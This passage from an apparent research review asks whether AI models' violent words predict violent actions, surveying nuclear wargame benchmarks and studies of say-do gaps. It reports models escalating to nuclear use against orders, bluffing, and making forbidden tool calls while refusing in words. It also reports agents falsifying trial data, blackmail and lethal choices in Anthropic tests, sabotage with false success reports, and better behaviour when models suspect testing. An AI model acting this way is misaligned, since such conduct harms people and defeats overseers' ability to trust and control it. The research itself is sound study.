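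Their escalation score is also a poor measure of violence. It counts four actions as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, threatening to leave an alliance, and "rhetorical escalation", or aggressive public statements. A model therefore scores the same whether it has Denmark denounce Washington in a furious press release or has the United States send warships. This is a serious problem for testing whether violent words lead to violent acts, because some of what the score counts as action is only words. A framing that made the models talk more harshly and do nothing else would still raise the score.

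Some of the data are also doubtful. Adl and Williams label 317 of their 2,572 English games as mock data, produced by a stand-in program instead of real calls to the models, and the totals show that they kept these games in the English results. Their software also recorded a friendly offer whenever a model failed to respond. These faults alone probably don't explain the near-tripling of escalation, but they make the exact percentages unreliable.

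### Calming a model without retraining it

If the task causes escalation, a model's users should be able to reduce it without changing the training text. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried to do this with a small open model, Mistral-7B. They rebuilt a version of Rivera and colleagues' simulation in which eight countries start without a conflict and act over 14 days. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran each condition ten times.

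| Condition | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Write about balancing goals and risks first | 4.61 | −28% |
| Write about de-escalation first | 2.76 | −57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |

The most effective change was to have the model write privately about ways to de-escalate before it chose its actions. Nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per country in each simulation to zero. The instruction more or less told the model which kind of action to prefer, which makes this result less surprising. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the countries still achieved their objectives, so a country that gave up everything would score very well.

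The summary of research on escalation had little effect. It was only 50 words at the end of a prompt of about 1,800, which is very little text compared with a training corpus, and it was mostly a warning that rivals might misread military moves. The result is therefore weak evidence against the explanation from Panda and Reddie, who blame a shortage of writing about restraint.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The model gives each possible next token a score z, and the chance of picking token i is

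p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose that a model picks between two tokens, one leading to talks and one to an attack, and that the chances are 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become about 94% and 6%. A lower temperature makes the likelier choice likelier still.

Lowering the temperature cut the average score by almost half, though it changed neither the task nor anything the model had learned. Many of this model's escalatory moves were therefore probably rare choices that came up by chance, as some will over 14 days with eight countries. This makes it hard to attribute all the escalation to the goals alone or the text alone. The result may not apply to larger models, since Elbaum and Panter deliberately picked a small one with little safety training.

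### Why a task may only bring out a disposition

The usual reply to the task view is that a task can trigger a disposition without creating it. Suppose a manager tells two human assistants to free up Friday no matter what. One deletes every calendar, and the other asks her colleagues which meetings they can move. The instruction explains why both assistants acted, but not why they acted so differently.

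Models differ in the same way. In the basic version of Chupilkin's game, GPT-5 went to war in 19 of 20 games and Sonnet in none, under identical rules. In the Greenland game, 8.4% of Claude Opus 4.7's actions were escalatory, compared with 31.7% for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models the same escalation scenarios, and the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23%. These gaps show that choices depend on the model as well as the task. But like the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they could come from post-training as easily as from web text.

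A better argument for the influence of text is that models respond to details that don't change the rules. Jensen and colleagues swapped the name of the country in the same scenarios. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, and in 10% when they advised the United States. By comparison, telling models that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about eight percentage points for any model. A model can only learn how North Korea is supposed to behave from what people have written about it. Some of the difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies, but it still comes from the text.

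An even plainer case comes from League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, in which the AI player leading France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. No goal or menu required the invasion, and the model was repeating history. They suggest that researchers map when models reason about a game and when they recite. Backward induction could also be recitation, because the argument appears in many game theory textbooks. Telling a model that there are exactly ten rounds changes its incentives, but it also makes the game look like a textbook exercise with a well-known answer.

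Touchent's game most clearly separates the effect of incentives from that of language. In one version, Alpha was already winning by 55% to 10% and didn't need to launch. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same English prompt each time and changed only the language it had to reason in. The model launched in 93% of 30 runs when it reasoned in English and in 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. When the prompt was also in Japanese, the rate fell to 7%. The payoffs were the same throughout. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often brought up civilian deaths, which were not in the prompt.

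Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the memory of the atomic bombings, carries moral associations that English writing mostly lacks. That is plausible, though Touchent could not inspect the training data, and safety training may also work differently in the two languages. However, when Alpha was losing badly and only a launch could save it, Sonnet launched in 90% of the Japanese runs and 97% of the ordinary English ones. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. A strong enough incentive can evidently override whatever a model has learned about restraint, at least in a game with invented countries.

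### What would tell the two explanations apart

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one model version that the developer can't update halfway through. Players would receive a goal in half the games and set their own in the other half. Within each half, some players would choose their moves from a menu and others would describe them freely. A few hundred games would probably show whether the goal, the menu or the two together produce escalation.

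The experiment would not show where a disposition comes from, because every game would use a model trained on the same text. To find out, someone would have to repeat the experiment with a second model that differs only in its training text, such as one trained without violent exaggeration. The invented numbers below are rates of violent choices under three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Ordinary text, no set goal | Ordinary text, told to win | Text without violent exaggeration, no set goal | Text without violent exaggeration, told to win |
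|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 5% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Text alone | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Task triggers what the text taught | 5% | 80% | 5% | 30% |

The first and last rows are identical for the ordinary model, so experiments that change only the task, like nearly all of those above, can't distinguish the two explanations, however many games the researchers run. The explanations differ only in the final column, where a model trained on different text faces the same pressure to win. Researchers who tested that model without a goal would also see no difference, and might wrongly conclude that the text had no effect.

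An easier test would use one trained model and change only the style of its briefing. One version could describe the crisis in the language of a foreign ministry, and the other in the language of a forum where people exaggerate, writing "nuke them all" about minor annoyances like parking. The goals, moves and payoffs would stay the same. If only the task matters, the model should launch equally often in both. A difference would show that violent exaggeration in a prompt can affect a choice. The model might launch more often if it took the exaggeration as encouragement, or less often if it took it as a sign that nobody is serious.

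## What models choose in escalation benchmarks

No published escalation benchmark appears to include a formal briefing rewritten in the language of an internet forum. The existing benchmarks show how often models choose violence in a crisis and what reasons they give. If violent exaggeration had a large effect on agents, those reasons might contain traces of it.

### How moves become a score

To turn a list of moves into a number, Rivera and colleagues sorted their 27 actions into six categories, numbered 1 to 6, and gave category x a score of 2^x − 4.

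| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

Suppose a country opens peace talks (−2) and sends its neighbour a message (0) on Monday. On Tuesday it builds up its army (4) and imposes a blockade (12), which counts here as non-violent. On Wednesday it bombs a port (28). Its total score is 42, an average of 14 per day.

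The scores depend on a judgement about how much worse some actions are than others. On this scale, 30 peace offers cancel out one nuclear attack. A country in the simulation can take about three actions a day for 14 days, so it could launch a nuclear attack, offer peace 30 times and finish with a score of zero. An average score is therefore hard to interpret without a count of nuclear attacks.

### Four assistants and a base model

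In each of Rivera and colleagues' simulations, one model controlled all eight countries. Some countries wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. The simulations had three versions, which began with no incident, an invasion or a cyberattack, and each model played each version ten times. The table covers the version with no incident. The first three columns of figures are shares of all the model's actions.

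| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78% | 0% | 0% | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.02% | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.74% | 0.03% | 0% | 4.79 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.84% | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-Base | 11.60% | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |

GPT-4-Base was the only one of the five models trained without human feedback. It launched about one nuclear attack for every three messages it sent, and its nuclear rate stayed close to 7% in the other two versions. Yet GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher average score in all three versions. By the published counts, nuclear attacks made up about 57% of GPT-4-Base's score and only 3% of GPT-3.5's. About half of GPT-3.5's score came from posturing.

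The comparison of GPT-4-Base with GPT-4 comes closest to isolating the effect of post-training. It suggests that a model is much more likely to choose extreme violence after pretraining alone, and that post-training removes most of this tendency. But a base model also has little training in following instructions, and the researchers gave this one a shorter history of the game to fit its memory. Some of its attacks may reflect confusion about the task, since a player choosing at random from the 27 actions would pick any given one 3.7% of the time.

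Even the calmer models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. They also kept building up their armies, although disarmament would have improved their political stability. Later models have behaved similarly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

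### How national security experts played

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares models with people in the same position, which helps in judging whether the models are too aggressive. In the study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played a wargame, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the president on when to open fire and whether to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the team plans a response.

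The two moves offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5's choices did not differ significantly from the experts' on 16 of them, GPT-4's on 10 and GPT-4o's on 9.

*AI Arms and Influence* cites this research as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than experts, but the results are mixed. Lamparth and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive when they wrote out a discussion among the players before deciding. This brought them closer to the experts, so they had apparently been less aggressive than the experts without the discussion. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as its discussions grew longer. These results weaken one argument for the inheritance view, that models escalate where people hold back.

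The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. Oddly, GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included these priorities. It may have acted on the first and given too little weight to the third.

The researchers also tried describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. Neither description significantly changed any model's moves. If models learn characters from text, the word "sociopath" should lead them to play a violent one. But the result is weak evidence against that view, because the models simulated the team's meeting badly. Their players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions told them to argue.

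### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in a longer game. The models played as leaders of two nuclear-armed countries that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

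In every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then chose a public signal, which announced what it would do, and a private action, which could be different. The 30 actions ranged from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities). The players read descriptions of the actions but never saw the numbers. Both players' actions took effect at the same time. Actions at the nuclear levels carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which pushed the action up by one to three steps.

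The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels in its 14 games, counting both sides when it played itself. The level names are Payne's.

| Level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

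Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a game in which each side believed the other was about to strike. The other two were accidents: GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule escalated both to all-out war. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never did.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models and reached tactical nuclear use in one game out of six. With a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use in every game and won 75% of its games. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on territory on the last turn, chose a limited nuclear strike on the grounds that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won.

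The games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. One briefing said that whichever side struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another mentioned the nuclear taboo, then told players to consider all options because their country faced annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the tournament can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

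Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was returning its forces to their original positions, which happened 45 times (6.9% of choices). Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in.

A simpler explanation is that the rules gave a player little reason to concede unless it expected the enemy to do the same. The player with the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Heavy fighting wore down both armies, but territory decided the winner. If the enemy launched a conventional offensive worth 80, standing still (0) left a gap of 80, and a small concession (−5) widened it to 85.

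### What the 95% refers to

The 95% figure for nuclear use that had surprised League and Dawson has two meanings in *AI Arms and Influence*. It is first the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and later the share with tactical nuclear use. Both are 20 of the 21 games. The exception in the second count must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, because neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

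The count of nuclear use may also include threats. It covers every action that scores 450 or more, including a threat to destroy cities (850) and a final warning (950). Payne mentions elsewhere that players made such threats three times when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games, and nobody used one later, then actual use occurred in 17 of 21 games, or 81%. The count also includes accidents, so the share of games with deliberate use could be lower still.

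Nuclear use also looks more common per game than per action. The players took about 650 actions. Of those at 450 or above, 28 were followed by another turn, and the final turns of the 21 games can have added at most 42 more, so at most 11% of actions reached that level. Either rate is far too high to justify letting a model make such a decision.

### Public signals and private actions

Payne reports that the models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time. Weighting the three models by their number of turns gives roughly 67%.

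| Model | Matched its signal | Did more than it signalled | Did less than it signalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

Claude tended to go further than it signaled and GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it signaled, while Gemini did both about equally. These rates depend on an uneven scale, because an action counts as a match if it is within 50 points of the signal. Announcing a formal protest (3) and then sending troops across the border (50) therefore counts as a match, but announcing a threat to cities (850) and then issuing a final warning (950) does not.

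The uneven scale also affects Payne's claim that Claude built trust at low stakes and deceived its rivals at high stakes. Claude matched its signals in 84% of actions below 200, but exceeded them in 70% of actions between 200 and 500 and in 60% of those above 500. Part of this pattern would appear even if Claude had no plan to deceive. An action near the top of the scale has many possible signals below it and few above, so even a player who signalled at random would usually seem to exceed its signals there.

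Threats were a poor guide to which model would be more violent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") that Payne counted, and Claude made 34. GPT-5.2 played more turns, but far fewer than seven times as many. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's actions averaged 78 on the scale, compared with 187 for Claude.

Other models learned to discount GPT-5.2's threats, and Gemini lost one game as a result. On turn 18 of 20, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional offensive. On the next turn, Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was "bluffing". GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned them into all-out war.

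According to the register view, a model should learn much the same lesson from the web, namely that most threats are empty. Gemini's mistake shows the danger of applying that lesson to the rare threat that is real. But a bluff differs from violent exaggeration because a player who bluffs wants the enemy to believe the threat, while the office worker expects his colleagues to know that he won't burn the building down. These results are therefore about deception and provide little evidence of how a model treats an obvious exaggeration.

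### Strikes on civilians

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) separates attacks by type of target, whereas an escalation score treats an attack on an airbase much like an attack on a hospital. The benchmark adapts Rivera and colleagues' simulation to an air war among six countries, and its 30 actions include five strikes each on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on purely civilian targets.

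Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations. At least one country struck a civilian target in 16.7% of Gemini's simulations, about a third of GPT-4o's and 66.7% of Llama's. Gemini averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o averaged 1.50 and Llama averaged 3.47. The models differed much less on dual-use targets, which they struck about 15 to 17 times per simulation.

Drinkall also estimated the deaths from each kind of strike by averaging the death tolls of three real attacks of that kind. A strike on a bridge counts as five deaths and one on a hospital as 210. The average for dual-use and civilian strikes rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the models chose strikes that were more harmful to civilians as the war went on.

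In each simulation, six countries take three actions a turn for 14 turns, which gives a model 252 chances to order a civilian strike. If each action had a one in 1,000 chance of being a civilian strike, 22% of simulations would contain at least one (1 − 0.999^252). A player choosing at random would order about 42 civilian strikes per simulation, 12 times as many as Llama did. So the models mostly avoided civilian targets, though far less reliably than a real commander must. Drinkall also warns that the menu of actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of them were strikes.

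### Thousands of single questions

NDM Bench, the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, uses single questions instead of the long game. It is a joint project of Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 are about a crisis and offer the same five choices: do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. Varying the country and wording across the full set produces 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the choices in a new random order each time.

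Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear weapons in 1.9% of its answers on crises, the highest rate of any model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, reaching 22% for the Chinese model GLM-4.7. The differences in how often models chose a nuclear option therefore came almost entirely from how often they made threats.

Many answers also changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs but not others. These prompts produced 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, which means that much of its apparent aggressiveness came from cases where it could easily have answered differently. Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis, but it was also the most likely to use nuclear weapons and the most likely to do nothing.

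Restraint in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A general taste for violence, or a general aversion to it, should appear across many situations, and it is hard to see either in these results.

GPT-5.2 also played in Payne's tournament and Touchent's game, which allows a rough comparison. It chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, but it reached the level of tactical use in all of Payne's games with a deadline and launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of answers and the others are shares of games, but that can't explain all of it. With a 2% chance per turn, an 11-turn game would include nuclear use only about 20% of the time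 (1 − 0.98^11).

GPT-5.2 had presumably learned from the same text in all three tests, so the tasks must account for much of the difference. Because only the task changed, this doesn't rule out an effect of the text. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns that the benchmark cannot determine why models differ.

### How far to trust a wargame

Wargames can lead to nuclear war even when no player was trained on internet text. Lamparth and colleagues cite Emery's history of early American attempts to replace human wargamers with computer models. Play became more "rational", and nuclear use went up. Emery suspects that the computer models ignored costs of war that are hard to quantify, and that players need a realistic game to feel the weight of a decision. A language model's training text describes those costs, but a game that scores only territory gives the model no reason to consider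 them.

The prompts also assign the models characters to play. One of the two leaders in Payne's game is "unpredictable", makes dramatic gestures and has a high tolerance for risk. When Gemini described its unpredictability as a strategic asset, it was partly repeating the profile it was given. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently when given the same profiles, and kept their own styles when they switched sides. That is a good argument that the profiles don't explain everything, but they could still have made every model more aggressive.

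Real military use would probably look different. An analyst might ask a model to summarise reports or compare three plans, and a person would make the decision. Jensen and colleagues point out that the options they gave the models leave out ordinary steps such as consulting allies, sending a private signal or asking for more information. They add that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the models they tested. They have no human answers for comparison, so they can compare the models' forcefulness but can't say whether any model is too forceful.

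Benchmarks are still useful for finding failures that would be disastrous outside a game. A simulated strike on a hospital shows that a model can make that choice under some conditions, but none of these studies can show how often the model would do so in a real command post.

### Deterrence theory and rants

The reasons that models give for escalating are usually strategic. GPT-3.5 wrote about regional influence before its nuclear attack on a neighbour. In Payne's tournament, Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games and mentioned credibility about nine times per game. It also wrote about the risk of looking weak to other powers and of losing a chance that might not return. None of the reasoning that Payne quotes resembles an angry web post about an everyday annoyance.

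This is only weak evidence against a large effect of violent exaggeration. Payne's instructions asked the models to assess credibility on every turn, so some of the vocabulary came from the prompt. A formal briefing is also likely to get a formal reply, whatever led the model to its choice. Nobody appears to have counted how often the reasoning contains jokes, insults or hyperbole. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, and the paper includes only a few pages of it.

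GPT-4-Base's "We have it! Let's use it" is the obvious exception. This base model also used nuclear weapons far more often than the others, and both facts are what one would expect if casual violent talk from the web had survived in the model and affected its choices. But the researchers picked this one remark because it was striking, and the model may have given dull reasons for most of its attacks.

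Rivera and colleagues have released their simulation data, so someone could check whether the base model's tone is linked to its choices. Readers could sort the model's reasons into formal, casual and joking ones without seeing which actions followed, then compare how often each kind preceded a nuclear attack. A higher rate after joking reasons would be a first sign of a link. It would not show that the joking caused the attacks, because a model whose output had drifted from the task might produce both more jokes and more erratic choices.

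## Whether a model's words predict its actions

If GPT-4-Base's joking reasons preceded nuclear attacks more often than its sober ones did, its words would help to predict its actions. People often assume such a link without checking it, whether they infer from violent language that a model will act violently or from polite language that it won't. The table gives an example of each combination of language and action. The violent acts come from Rivera and colleagues' simulations, and the mild ones are invented.

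| | Mild act | Violent act |
|---|---|---|
| Mild words | A scheduling agent writes "I've asked if we could start at nine" and sends one email. | GPT-3.5 writes about regional influence and orders a full nuclear attack. |
| Violent words | A scheduling agent writes "The 8 a.m. must die" and sends the same email. | GPT-4-Base writes "We have it! Let's use it" and launches a nuclear strike. |

Testing whether a model's violent talk predicts its actions requires comparing runs that contain such talk with runs that don't, so one example isn't enough. Suppose a model talks violently in 50 of 1,000 runs and launches in 5 of those 50, and also launches in 95 of the other 950. It launches in 10% of runs either way, so its violent talk doesn't predict launches. Anyone who looked for launches by searching for violent talk would miss 95 of the 100.

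No published study seems to have filled in this table for violence. Payne compared signals with actions, but the threats in his tournament were bluffs rather than exaggerations. The closest large comparisons are about refusals.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models harmful requests in chat, then gave them matching requests along with tools for tasks such as changing a student's grade or making a wire transfer. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke a fixed rule, for example by leaving out a required approval. The study measured real attempts to use tools, though none was violent. The last column of the table is calculated from the rates they report.

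| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call where it had not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The models' words predicted their actions to some extent, since every model made fewer unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat. Llama's rate of unsafe calls was half as high on requests it had refused, while Qwen's was only slightly lower. A user who trusted Qwen's refusals would have been wrong about half the time.

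The comparison is imperfect because the requests with tools also named the tools to use, which may have encouraged some of the calls. Command R's low rates are less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues also found a direction in each model's activations that was associated with refusing. In four of the five models, it was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using any tool. The models' ability to refuse in words therefore somewhat influenced their actions, but it didn't reliably lead them to a safer action.

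A model can refuse a request and carry out the forbidden action in the same conversation. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested how six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, respond to attempts to obtain confidential data. Even when the instructions stressed safety, the models both refused in words and made a forbidden tool call in 219 of about 4,500 conversations. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 also made a forbidden call in 79% of the conversations in which it refused (211 of 266), compared with 7% for Claude.

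Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's final message, so in some cases the model may have fetched the data, seen what it was and then declined to share it. That is better than leaking the data, but a user who read only the refusal wouldn't know the model had opened a patient's file. In other cases, GPT-5.2 redacted personal details in its message while sending them in full through a tool.

### Stated values and chosen options

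Another test is to ask a model what it values and then give it a decision to make. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does this with ValAct-15K, a dataset of 15,000 questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts by people asking for advice. Each question has four options, and each option expresses a different value, such as benevolence, security or power. Ten models answered the questions, and 47 people answered a sample of them. Both the models and the people also completed a standard questionnaire about their values.

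The average correlation between stated values and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship. Each correlation is based on only ten values, so this difference is too small to show that models are less consistent than people.

The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between any two models. Their questionnaire answers varied more. A buyer who compared two models by their questionnaire answers would therefore expect the models' choices to differ much more than they did.

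In ValAct-15K, models only choose actions from a list, and the size of the gap between their stated values and their choices depends on how researchers ask the questions. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a separate paper, reports that stated values matched choices much better when models could answer the abstract questions neutrally. When models could also stay neutral in the concrete scenarios, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to about zero or below. The figure of 0.32 therefore reflects the question format as well as the models.

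*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) presents VALDI, a test in which the model's action is also text. For each of 4,941 personal dilemmas, a model states which of ten values its advice should encourage, then writes the advice. A second model judges which values the advice supports. GPT-4o scored about 0.45 for agreement between the stated values and the judged ones, where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.30.

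Asking GPT-4o to reason in four steps before giving its advice lowered the score to 0.42. Reasoning also lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen on a smaller sample, while Gemini 3 Flash improved slightly. Part of the gap probably comes from the judge, whose agreement with human labels was only moderately good (a kappa of about 0.62). Still, the result is a reason to doubt that careful moral reasoning shows what a model will do next.

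Models can sometimes describe themselves accurately. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of their own intentions became worse when fine-tuning made their answers harmful, and improved when further training corrected the answers. However, both the answers and the descriptions were text. The models fine-tuned on a misaligned model's self-descriptions behaved worse as agents than their statements suggested.

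### Wrong beliefs, wrong preferences and failures to act on them

An agent might set fire to an office because it believes the building is a simulation. It might also know that the building is real and not care, or care but choose the wrong command. All three cases end in the same fire, but only the second clearly shows a violent disposition.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in a harmless setting. The model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Over 200 runs it made 3,194 real moves, each of which determined where the agent stood next.

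The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about its position and the door from its activations, and inferred its preferences from its moves. They then calculated

gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move it made)

where both values depend on the model's own estimated beliefs and preferences. If moving left is worth 5 by the model's own lights and moving up is worth 3, a model that moves up has a gap of 2. A model with false beliefs can have a gap of zero, because it may act sensibly on what it wrongly believes.

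The average gap between the model's beliefs and its moves was 0.467 when it had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. In VALDI, by contrast, reasoning mostly took advice further from stated values.

These gaps are only as reliable as the estimates of the model's preferences. After the model reasoned, its inferred preferences predicted 45% of its moves on held-out test positions, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions. Some apparent failures to act on a preference may instead be errors in estimating it.

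Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose. In 753 decisions, the model clearly wrote in its reasoning which move it would make. The forced choice had nearly always settled on the final answer before that statement, typically about 500 tokens earlier. A monitor that looks for statements such as "I'll do it" may therefore detect a decision only after the model has made it.

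Violent exaggeration in training text could affect either an agent's beliefs or its preferences. One security agent might learn to treat every joke about bombs as a real threat and respond with force, even though it has no preference for violence. Another might recognise the joke but have learned to give less weight to injuries. Both could use force, so counting violent acts would not distinguish them.

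### Models that condemn harm and then cause it

Grid worlds and questionnaires give a model no incentive to do harm. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) created one by giving 12 models a target that they could not reach honestly. In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. MiniMax M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the 25 patients who did not qualify and called the changes "data quality corrections".

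The models ran commands in a sandbox, so they changed real files, though the patients were fictional. Across 40 scenarios, the share of runs with deliberate misconduct ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues then showed each model its own record and asked it to judge it. The models condemned 247 of the 298 runs in which they had misbehaved. Seven of the 11 models that had misbehaved condemned at least 82% of their own bad runs.

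The models could recognise the misconduct when asked to look for it. It is less certain that they recognised it while working, because when judging they had a scoring guide and no target to meet. But anyone who had relied on the models' opinions of data falsification would have predicted far less of it than occurred.

Anthropic's 2025 tests of agentic misalignment covered blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and models from several companies took harmful actions in them. In the scenario with a lethal choice, the model could use a simulated override to stop the rescue of a simulated person. Ordinary chatbots readily say that killing a person is wrong, yet some models made the lethal choice when they had the tools and a reason to use them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) later drew on this scenario.

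Kutasov and colleagues report that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in this test. That is better evidence of how a model will act than its promise not to blackmail anyone, but good test results can also be misleading. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like the test, and it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

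Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe newer failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on an AI experiment that it had objected to. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it replaced the key data with zeros and then reported that the run had "COMPLETED successfully". The report contained nothing hostile, but it left out the file that posed the danger.

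In another simulation, a company's founder asks an agent to help hide a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In a different run of the same scenario, it explained that the founder's figure would mislead investors and refused to send it. That refusal was a poor guide to what the model would do in the next run.

Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios in which models fail and tailored some to particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank models or forecast their behavior. None of the new cases involves violence. Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7%.

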